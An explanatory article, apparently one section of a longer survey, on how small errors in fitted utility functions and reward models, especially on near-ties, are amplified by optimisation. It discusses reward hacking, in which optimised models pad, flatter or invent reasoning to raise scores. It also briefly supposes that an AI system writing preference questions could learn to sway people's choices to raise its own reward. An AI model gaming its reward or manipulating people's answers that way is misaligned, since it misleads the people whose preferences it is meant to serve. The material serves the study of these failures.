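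In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that if the fitted function's root-mean-square error is ε, the regret of best-of-N selection is in some cases at least about √N × ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows with N, but generating more responses also makes it more likely that one of them is very good, so there is a best value of N. Huang and colleagues warn that developers may have no way of knowing what it is.

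Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues compare the system with a better one that gives certain good responses more often. They define C as how many times more likely the better system is than the original to give a response, averaged over the better system's responses. For any selection method, there are cases in which the regret is at least √C × ε / 4. If ε is 0.01 and C is 10,000, this minimum is 0.25.

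These theorems describe worst cases, in which errors are concentrated on rare responses. Huang and colleagues accept that their bounds may be conservative, and errors spread more evenly would do less damage. The average error can be small whether the errors are concentrated or spread out.

Elicited utility functions have the same weakness. Suppose a person compares a few hundred simple lotteries, and a program then uses the fitted function to search through every possible investment portfolio. The function's error on the lotteries is weak evidence about its error on the portfolio the program selects.

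### Heavy-tailed errors

The optimizer's curse is fairly mild with normal errors because extreme ones are rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows, so a long search is much more likely to find a huge one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error is critical to whether optimising an imperfect measure merely stops helping or becomes harmful.

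Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the fitted utility into true utility plus an error. They consider an optimiser that picks at random from all options whose fitted utility is above a cutoff, and ask what happens as the cutoff rises. If the error is independent of true utility, there are two main cases:

- If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the average true utility of the chosen options falls back to the average for all options. An extremely high score is almost always the result of a huge error.
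- If the error has a light enough tail, such as a normal distribution, and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility of the chosen options rises without limit.

In the first case, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, the result is no better than random choice, although its fitted utility is enormous. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

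Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when every response is as likely from the new model as from the old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model's average score can then rise by any amount with almost no divergence.

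For instance, suppose the original model's responses score above s with probability 1/s³ when s is large. A new model could score above 1,000 once in 100 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead scored above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 attempts, the average would again rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. When true utility has a light tail, such a small change leaves average true utility almost unchanged.

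Best-of-n selection is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the average score of the selected response grows no faster than a power of log n.

Kwa and colleagues also note that catastrophic Goodhart can't occur if the score is bounded. An elicited function that runs from 0 to 1 meets this condition, but it may stop doing so once an analyst extrapolates it to larger sums of money or adds it up over a growing population. A bounded score doesn't prevent the losses from rare options described above, where every score was between 0 and 1.

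### Errors that depend on true utility

The more reassuring results for light-tailed errors assume that the error is independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed, but they think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption.

In one example, normal errors with an average of zero are still harmful. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The fitted function scores options with true utility between −1 and 1 with a large random error, and scores all others exactly. As the score cutoff for choosing options rises, nearly all the options above it are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The average true utility of the chosen options therefore can't rise much above 1, even though far better options exist.

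Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study errors that are correlated with true utility. In one example, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when true utility is near its minimum of 0, so stronger optimisation pushes true utility towards 0. They also prove that when true utility and the error are both normally distributed, optimisation keeps raising true utility as long as true utility varies more than the error.

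Among near-ties, this condition may well fail, because the true differences are small by definition. Let a be the variance of true utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For normal variables, each extra unit of fitted utility then changes true utility by an average of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the error is independent of true utility, c is 0 and the result is positive, so optimisation helps at least a little. But if the error varies twice as much as true utility and tends to be higher for worse options, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the result is −0.25. Each unit gained in fitted utility then comes with a loss of a quarter of a unit of true utility. This could happen if a reward model gave high scores to a superficial feature that people slightly dislike, and the responses were otherwise almost equally good.

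## What has happened when AI systems optimised learned preferences?

Optimising a language model against a reward model usually improves its responses at first. If optimisation continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but better measures of quality often level off or fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It happens even when the training labels contain no near-tie noise, so such noise can't be the only cause.

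Most experiments measure quality with an artificial judge, because people would have to compare a very large number of responses.

### Gold models and proxies

The standard design comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used two methods to optimise a GPT-3 language model against each proxy: best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

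The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is how quickly the benefit erodes. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more responses than that would give worse results on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

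With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

Larger proxies also had a smaller β. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early.

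### What later experiments added

Developers can also train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation.

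Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts when choosing from up to 8,192 responses.

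This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Their theory explains why growth is slow. It treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so a system can't do better than choosing the best of those 2M. As with the optimizer's curse, the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

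Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest language model's responses, then they retrained the proxy and optimised against it again. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

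Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing gains of this kind. If a distance d is split equally into k rounds, their reinforcement-learning formula gives an extra gain of βd log k over a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and response bias

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response as better, however small the difference, so the labels contained no noise from near-ties. They also contained no response bias, because the gold model's scores defined quality. The gold score still eventually fell, so overoptimisation can occur without either.

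Normally distributed errors that are independent of true quality reduce the benefit of optimisation but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore expected unfamiliar outputs to be the main cause of the reversal. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They argued for this explanation but did not test it separately.

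Wolf and colleagues' results support it, since labelling the optimised model's responses makes them familiar to the next proxy. But their most successful version also trained on more comparisons each round, so its results don't separate the effect of familiar outputs from that of more data.

Aouad and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of noise. They retrained their two smaller proxies on the same pairs, but drew each label from the noisy choice rule, which made labels on near-ties almost random. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold score still grew in line with √(log M), but this relationship explained about 95–96% of the variation, compared with 99% for clean labels. They suggest that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. They plot the gold scores for both sets of labels but don't report how much the noise lowered them.

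Experiments with a gold model cannot measure people's response bias, because no people take part. In studies of deployed methods, all three causes may be present and are hard to separate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the gap between score and quality to padding, flattery and invented reasoning. A padded response might score well because annotators favoured length in the original comparisons, which is response bias, or because the reward model extrapolated from moderate lengths to extreme ones. The final score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would need people to judge the optimised responses under conditions that removed the bias.

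### Training on close pairs

Treating near-ties as clear preferences can make a model worse, even when every label is correct. Standard training adjusts the score gap between two responses in proportion to z − P, where z is the label (1 if the first response wins) and P is the model's predicted chance that people prefer the first response. P is always below 1, so a label of 1 keeps pushing the scores apart, however slight the preference was. Many answers about the same pair would balance out, but most datasets have only one label per pair. Labelling a tie as 0.5 pulls the gap towards zero.

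In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the smallest difference in score formed a close pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English.

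Adding the close pairs to DPO training lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the original model, probably because DPO treated tiny differences as full preferences. The labels can't have been wrong by the measure used to grade the results, because that measure, BLEURT, also chose the winners. Including about 14,000 close pairs (15% of the data) had a similar effect in a third test, on summaries of online posts.

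When Chen and colleagues instead labelled the close pairs as ties, adding them no longer reduced quality. One of the two tie models they used, by Rao and Kupper (1967), resembles a semiorder with noise added. Including close pairs also kept the optimised model nearer to the original, even with ordinary DPO.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 61,000 pairs of responses in the UltraFeedback dataset by the difference between the ratings that AI models had given them. They used DPO to train separate models on 5,000 pairs each with small, medium and large differences. The larger the differences in the training pairs, the more often the model's responses won in AI-judged comparisons.

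They then kept the 7,387 closest pairs but used them only to teach the model to imitate the preferred response. With a Llama model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using about 18,700 or 30,700 pairs only for imitation gave length-adjusted win rates of 6.5% and 3.8% respectively.

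This study can't show how much of the harm from close pairs comes from noise. The AI ratings may be biased or wrong, and Pang and colleagues point to another cause, which is that training on two very similar responses can make the model less likely to produce either. They also trained on the pairs in order from clear to close, which may explain some of the improvement.

Labelling ties also helps when training reward models. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, held the number of training pairs fixed and found that including some ties labelled 0.5 produced better reward models than using clear preferences alone. They note that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but discarded the two weakest.

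Other results are less consistent:

- *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that the standard method often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while a method that allows for ties clusters those gaps near zero.
- *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 in three simulated puzzles, using 10,000 labels. Most differences were within the margin of error.
- *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found lower regret with less ambiguous labels, but on synthetic data.
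- *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that training on numerical ratings beat training on pairs by a large margin. The paired dataset omitted responses that annotators couldn't distinguish, so either the format or the missing ties could explain this.

There is good reason not to label near-ties as clear preferences, but weaker evidence that keeping them as ties is better than dropping them.

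### How reward models score close pairs

Reward models often predict a winner where people see a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Diverging Preferences* using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. For 500 pairs not used in training, the table shows the average predicted chance that people would choose the higher-scoring response.

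| Reward model | Pairs with a clear preference | Pairs most people called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 84% | 76% |
| Trained on majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on every individual label | 67% | 58% |

These predictions can't fall below 50%, because they refer to the response the model scores higher. Small random errors would therefore put the average for ties somewhat above 50%. But Skywork's average of 76% means it typically scores a tie as if the difference were at the discrimination threshold. Using every label instead of the majority verdict reduces the overconfidence about ties, but also makes predictions about clear preferences less decisive.

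Reward models also agree less with people's rankings when the items are closer together in those rankings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings with votes on EloEverything, a website where users choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation was 0.29, so models and users ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Agreement fell to about 60% among the users' top 100 items and to 54% among the bottom 100, just above the 50% expected by chance.

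Near-ties would produce a drop like this, but they don't explain why the models agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs. Independent noise wouldn't make different models depart from people's rankings in the same way. The models may share a bias, or they may have departed from people's rankings because website users also saw pictures and other context that the models lacked.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgements for each example, using open-ended prompts such as requests for a metaphor. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when annotators disagreed, even though the responses were of similar overall quality. With so many judgements per example, much of this disagreement probably reflects taste rather than momentary error.

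Some tests now check for false precision directly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes questions with several correct answers. To do well on them, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers.

### Annotator agreement and the limit on accuracy

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any model can predict a single annotator's choice. If each annotator independently picks the more popular of two responses with probability q, a model does best by always picking that response, which matches a single annotator with probability q.

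The agreement rate A depends on q as it did for one person's repeated answers to the same question. If q is the same for every pair, the maximum accuracy is therefore (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. If some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, the maximum is A. Any other mixture gives a maximum between these two values.

| Agreement between two annotators | Maximum accuracy if some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses | Maximum accuracy if all pairs are equally hard |
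|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A reward model with 75% accuracy could therefore be close to perfect on one dataset and poor on another.

*TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning project, applies the same idea to judgements with three possible answers. Annotators agreed 71.7% of the time. If every judgement is equally hard, this implies that a model could match an annotator at most 83.9% of the time, and that a model that did so 60.3% of the time would be right about 68.9% of the time. Equal difficulty also implies that all three annotators should agree in about 59% of cases, as they did. If the judgements were instead a mixture of obvious cases and pure guesses, the expected figure would be 62%.

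Disagreement is common in general-purpose datasets too. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs. After they excluded pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

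Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these disagreements and found that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Many annotators probably had real but conflicting preferences. If so, a model that knew who was choosing could exceed the limits in the table, which apply to a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Some labels are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to find and reverse doubtful labels, then asked people whether they agreed. People agreed with 57% of the reversals made with a single older reward model, little better than chance, and with 92% of those made with a combination of two newer models. People would not agree so strongly on near-ties, so most of the labels reversed with the newer models were probably mistakes.

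Combining people's preferences can also produce cycles. Suppose a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this example to show that no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. If all three comparisons count equally, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, so the reward model predicts ties where the group has clear preferences. A model that distinguishes more finely between responses exposes more of these cycles. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

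The study of legal documents showed that a model can learn the correct order even when individual labels have low accuracy, as long as the errors are independent.

### From text to lotteries

No published experiment appears to have fitted a utility function to a person's choices between lotteries, optimised it, and measured how much errors on near-ties harmed that person. The text experiments are still relevant because the statistics are similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a reward model as an estimate of a hidden utility from noisy comparisons.

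The results on data size probably don't carry over to utility functions fitted to choices between lotteries. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. But lotteries share outcomes, so a better estimate of the utility of $50 improves the estimate for every lottery that includes $50. With a fixed set of outcomes, sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, and the fitted function could become accurate much faster than a reward model does.

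The downturn from unfamiliar outputs is also less likely when the outcomes are a few amounts of money that all appeared in the questions, because a new lottery then only changes their probabilities. The danger returns if the optimiser can bring about outcomes that the questions didn't cover, such as much larger sums or complicated futures. The utility function then extrapolates, as a reward model does with unusual text.

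Inconsistency in one person's answers limits prediction accuracy, as disagreement between annotators does. When someone's repeated answers about lotteries agree 75–85% of the time, even their exact utility function would predict their next answer only about 75–92% of the time, depending on how many questions are near-ties.

The results on training with close pairs should also apply when the fitted function is flexible and each question is answered only once. Repeating questions reduces the problem, because the noisy choice rule converts a 55–45 split into a small utility gap. Keeping only the winner of each split before fitting would discard that information and could turn a near-tie into a strong preference.

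## How can another party exploit fine distinctions?

Another party can profit from near-ties by trading with a person who can't tell the options apart, by selling to a program that maximises the fitted function, or by influencing the answers used to fit it.

### Trading a person in a circle

In the earlier semiorder, the threshold is 1 and the utilities are A = 0, B = 0.6 and C = 1.2. Someone who owns C swaps it for B and then swaps B for A, because the options in each swap tie. But they prefer C to A, so they pay to get C back. They end up with the option they started with and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and in principle the other party can repeat it as often as they like.

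Each lap earns the other party little. If the person pays only when C minus the payment still beats A by more than the threshold, the payment must be worth less than 0.2. Options linked by two ties in a row can differ in utility by at most two thresholds, so a lap through three options always yields less than one threshold, though longer chains of ties can yield more.

A gradual threshold slows the cycle but does not prevent it. Under the noisy choice rule, a person would accept each of the two downward swaps about 34% of the time, so a trader who can repeat an offer for free needs about three attempts per swap. The person would then agree 75% of the time to pay 0.2 to get C back. This assumes that they judge every offer afresh. That is doubtful, because most participants in the repeated-choice experiments who noticed the repetition tried to be consistent.

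### Refusing tied trades

Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that someone who is indifferent between two options has no obligation to swap them. If they know the whole sequence of offers in advance, they also have a reason not to, because keeping C costs nothing, while accepting B could leave them with A or make them pay to get C back. If they don't know what is coming, they may lose money, but losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily irrational.

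The trader could try to break the ties with small bonuses, but with a threshold, a small bonus usually doesn't turn a tie into a preference. B would need a bonus worth more than 1.6 before the person definitely preferred it to C, which is far more than the trader could recover. Gustafsson accepts that assuming small bonuses break ties partly begs the question, but argues that people whose ties remain despite small bonuses are vulnerable in another way. If they know they may later choose arbitrarily between tied options, they can have reason to pay a small fee now to avoid the risk of a larger one.

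Gustafsson's other repair replaces the options with gambles on a wheel with red, blue and green sections:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | C | A | B |
| Gamble 2 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |

Gamble 1 gives a better outcome than Gamble 2 on red and a tied outcome on the other colours. By a dominance principle, a gamble that is at least as good on every colour and better on one is better overall, so the person should prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. For the same reason, the person should prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, because it is better on green, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1, because it is better on blue. These preferences are strict, so the person now has a reason to pay for every swap.

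If the three sections are equally large, however, all three gambles offer the same one-in-three chance of A, B and C. Gamble 1's advantage of 1.2 over Gamble 2 on red equals the sum of its hidden disadvantages, 0.6 on blue and 0.6 on green. The dominance principle ignores those disadvantages because it counts tied outcomes as equally good. The repair therefore works against someone who insists that an undetectable difference is no difference. Someone who thinks ties can hide real differences should reject the principle in this case, and also has a reason to refuse the original swap of C for B.

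Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raised two other objections to an earlier version of the repair. The person may not believe that all three colours are possible, and the cycle breaks without all three. Their preferences may also depend on which event occurs. In Mongin's example, a climber is choosing between three mountains for next year and can tell two climbs apart only if their heights differ enough. All three will be equally dull if she turns out to be very fit and equally horrible if she is unfit, so she has a preference only if her fitness is fair. If the bets are on her fitness, she has too few strict preferences to complete a cycle. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but doesn't apply to everyone.

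### Very small payments

A money pump also needs a payment small enough for the person to accept. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up something, however little, to get it. He acknowledges that this assumption could fail if the person cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as coins or just-noticeable differences in pleasure. The trader could then ask for a small chance of a payment instead.

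The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* replies that arbitrarily small chances may not exist either, because someone has to produce them with a physical device. A commenter suggests that a one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1 would be small enough for practical purposes. The reply is that what counts as small enough depends only on the person's own preferences.

This defends some cyclic preferences against the claim that anyone could exploit them, but the post concedes that a person with such preferences would behave almost exactly like someone who was indifferent. A trader who can collect only a billionth of a dollar each time around the cycle is no threat. The objection matters less for thresholds, because the trader can look for three options where the person clearly prefers C to A and would pay a worthwhile amount for the switch.

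### Money pumps in real markets

There is little evidence that anyone makes money this way. In the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, people suggested habitual gambling, payday loans and an acquaintance who kept buying games consoles and reselling them at a loss to pay the rent. None is a clear case, since a gambler may be paying for excitement and the man with the consoles may have been bad at budgeting. Several contributors thought the gains would usually be too small to bother with, or that people would notice and change their behaviour.

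Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much money a trader could make from the households whose supermarket purchases Dziewulski later used to estimate thresholds. Suppose a household pays $50 for basket X when Y costs $45, and later pays $50 for Y when X costs $46. A trader who bought Y for $45 and X for $46 could sell both to the household for $50 each, making $9 on $100 of spending.

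A trader could typically have extracted about 6% of food spending from the households with inconsistent purchases, or $12.80 a month on an average bill of $213. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained all of it, although their test is weak at detecting real inconsistency. They describe the trader as fictional. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) also uses extractable money to measure how far someone departs from maximising a utility function, and neither paper documents an actual money pump.

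Competition may be part of the reason. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even if their preferences are unusual or they mispredict their own future choices. A trader who tries to profit from a sequence of bad deals has to compete with others who could offer better ones.

But markets don't always prevent exploitation. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) model people who buy a lottery if they see that an earlier buyer did well. In their model, a market can exploit these people through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. These buyers judge lotteries by a poor rule, which is a different weakness from failing to notice small differences.

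### Selling to the fitted function

Nobody can trade a program around the original cycle if it maximises a fixed fitted utility function. With a threshold of 0.055, A, B and C might have fitted utilities of 0.700, 0.733 and 0.766. The program would then refuse to give up C for B, because B has the lower fitted utility. It accepts a trade only if its fitted utility rises after accounting for any payment, so no series of trades can bring it back to C with less money. The forum post *Money pumping* shows that the independence condition gives similar protection when the options are lotteries and some of the draws take place between trades.

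The same precision makes the program easy to overcharge. Suppose it books hotel rooms, and the fitted function values a dollar at 0.0001. Two rooms are equally good for the guest, but the function scores one 0.004 higher because of a detail in its description. The program will pay up to $40 more for that room, so a hotel that knows this can charge $39 more without offering the guest anything better.

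A guest who saw that the rooms were the same would choose the cheaper one. The program can't treat the cheaper room as dominant, because its utility function rates the expensive room as better. It pays for the expensive room for a net gain of 0.0001 in fitted utility, about a five-hundredth of the discrimination threshold.

A hotel that knows the function can also do much more damage than chance would. In the earlier two-option example, the optimiser lost at most about 0.0034 on average from a standard error of 0.02. Someone who knows the errors can offer only pairs that the function ranks wrongly, and set prices to capture nearly the whole error. The optimiser then loses almost 0.02 from an overestimate of 0.02, about six times the average loss from chance.

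The size of the errors limits the loss on any one purchase, but the seller can collect again on the next. Updating the function can even restore the cycle. Suppose it ranks B above A by 0.003, and after some new answers it ranks A above B by 0.003. A seller who charges the equivalent of 0.002 per swap can sell the program B before the update and A after it, so the program pays 0.004 to return to A. Near-ties are especially vulnerable because a few new answers can reverse them.

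### Learning what a program prefers

A seller can exploit the function without having a copy of it. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, treated AI models' choices of products, houses, job candidates and hotels as evidence of a hidden utility function and looked for pictures that would score higher. They edited features such as lighting and background while trying to keep the object or person the same.

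Simple edits to a picture made nine models from several companies about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to choose it. Refining the edits often added another 10 to 30 points. The researchers refined them using only one model's judgements, but the refined edits influenced the other models too. A seller might therefore learn enough from one widely available model to influence a buyer's program that uses a different one.

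The edits also influenced people. Among 154 participants, the original pictures won about 29–30% of their comparisons and the final versions 62–68%. These edits were easy to see, so the study isn't evidence that models respond to differences people can't detect. Some edits may have been real improvements, since Cherep and colleagues allowed changes to minor amenities. Evening out the presentation before each comparison reduced the effect on the models but didn't remove it. It also made their choices depend more on the order of the pictures.

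### Influencing the answers

Whoever writes the questions can influence the fitted function without hiding anything. The amounts people say they would pay rise far less than in proportion to the risk removed, so a questioner who wants a high value for preventing a death can ask only about removing very small risks. The questioner can also exploit the response biases described earlier, for example by choosing the order of the options.

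People might not even notice the cause of the tilt. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied whether small changes to photographs that make image-recognition programs mistake one thing for another also influence people.

In the first experiment, 38 people saw each photograph briefly and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Changes designed to suggest the wrong category increased errors by about 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with the same changes flipped upside down. These changes were fairly large and may have caused some of the errors by obscuring parts of the picture.

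Three further experiments, with about 390 people each, used smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. Since neither version was obviously right, a slight influence could decide the choice. On average across all sizes of change, people chose the predicted version 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

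The smallest change altered each pixel's colour values by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. In the last of these experiments, people shown this change chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while an image-recognition program that wasn't used to create the changes did so 85.3% of the time. The average effect on people was statistically reliable, but only about a fifth as large as the typical variation between participants. When researchers showed the same two pictures but asked about a different category, people's choices shifted towards the other picture, so they weren't just choosing the sharper one.

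### Later and conflicting results

Other studies differ on how well programs can predict such influence. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) examined images designed to fool programs and found that people agreed only weakly with the programs. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as which answers were available.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found much stronger effects with programs trained to resist manipulation. Small changes designed with these programs strongly disrupted people's judgements, even with nine categories to choose from. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that resistance to manipulation doesn't make a program categorise things as people do. People's choices agreed with one another's 81.3% of the time and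 with the programs' 67.3% of the time.

Information about a particular person can improve predictions of that person's answers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, created ambiguous handwritten digits that might look like a 3 to one person and a 7 to another. They collected about 500 answers from each of 18 people and trained a separate model on each person's answers. They then made new images designed so that one member of a pair would see a particular digit and the other member would see a different one. When the two people split between the intended digits, each saw the digit intended for them about 12 percentage points more often than with the first set of images. The digits were visibly ambiguous, so the result concerns near-ties more than hidden cues.

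### From pictures to preferences

None of these picture-recognition experiments tested whether barely noticeable cues change what people want. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that such cues might influence decisions on a large scale, but leave open whether the cues could, for instance, make a politician look more trustworthy.

If a cue did move an even choice between lotteries to 52–48, the fitted difference would change by about 0.08σ, or 0.004 with the illustrative noise scale. This change is about 7% of the discrimination threshold, so it would reverse the order of only very close pairs. An analyst would need about 2,500 answers to distinguish a 52–48 split from an even one with reasonable confidence.

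Small tilts can cause a large loss if someone directs many of them. In the earlier example with 100 features, undervaluing half of them by 0.002 per unit cancelled the whole gain from optimising. With enough answers, a questioner could produce the same errors by comparing the lowest and highest settings of each of those 50 features and tilting the answers about two percentage points towards the lowest. Random tilts of the same size would do less harm, because some would favour the better setting.

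### Deliberate and accidental exploitation

To run the trading cycle, a trader has to deliberately find suitable options, offer them in the right order and persuade the person to keep accepting. This is probably the least important of these risks in practice, because there is no documented case and the trader gains little from each lap.

Sellers can overcharge a program without such a plan, by trying different descriptions and keeping whichever sells best. They don't need to know that a fitted function is responsible. Cherep and colleagues expect competition to uncover such weaknesses even if nobody looks for them. An optimiser can also find overrated options by itself, as in the searches described earlier. A deliberate seller makes this worse by creating new options to suit the fitted function's errors and raising prices to match.

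Questions can be biased by accident or on purpose. An analyst may always list one kind of option first out of habit, while someone with a stake in the result can choose the order to influence the answers. An AI system could introduce the same bias without anyone intending it if it writes the questions and the resulting utility function determines its reward. Training would favour questions that led to higher reward, including those that did so by swaying people's choices between nearly equal options.

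## How can questions and fitting methods reduce the error?

### Repeating a question

If a person's errors are independent, they partly cancel when the person is asked about the same pair many times. The number of answers needed can be calculated from the noisy choice rule.

1. When the true difference Δ is small, the person picks the better option with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/(4σ).
2. Over n answers, the share of choices for the better option has a standard error of about 1/(2√n).
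3. To detect the difference, the excess over one half has to equal z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting Δ/(4σ) = z/(2√n) gives n = 4z²(σ/Δ)².

| True difference | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5σ | about 60 |
| 0.2σ | about 380 |
| 0.1σ | about 1,500 |
| 0.01σ | about 154,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. With 1,500 answers and a difference of 0.1σ, the observed share has only a 50% chance of reaching the level required to detect the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,100 answers. At ten seconds each, even 1,500 answers take more than four hours.

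The answers are also unlikely to be independent. People remember what they said and try to be consistent, and a passing mood can affect a whole session. If every pair of answers has a correlation of just 0.01, then 1,500 answers give about as much information as 94 independent ones, and no number of answers can give more than 100 independent ones would. The smallest detectable difference is then about 0.4σ. Spreading the questions over several days should help, because a mood or a memory then affects fewer answers.

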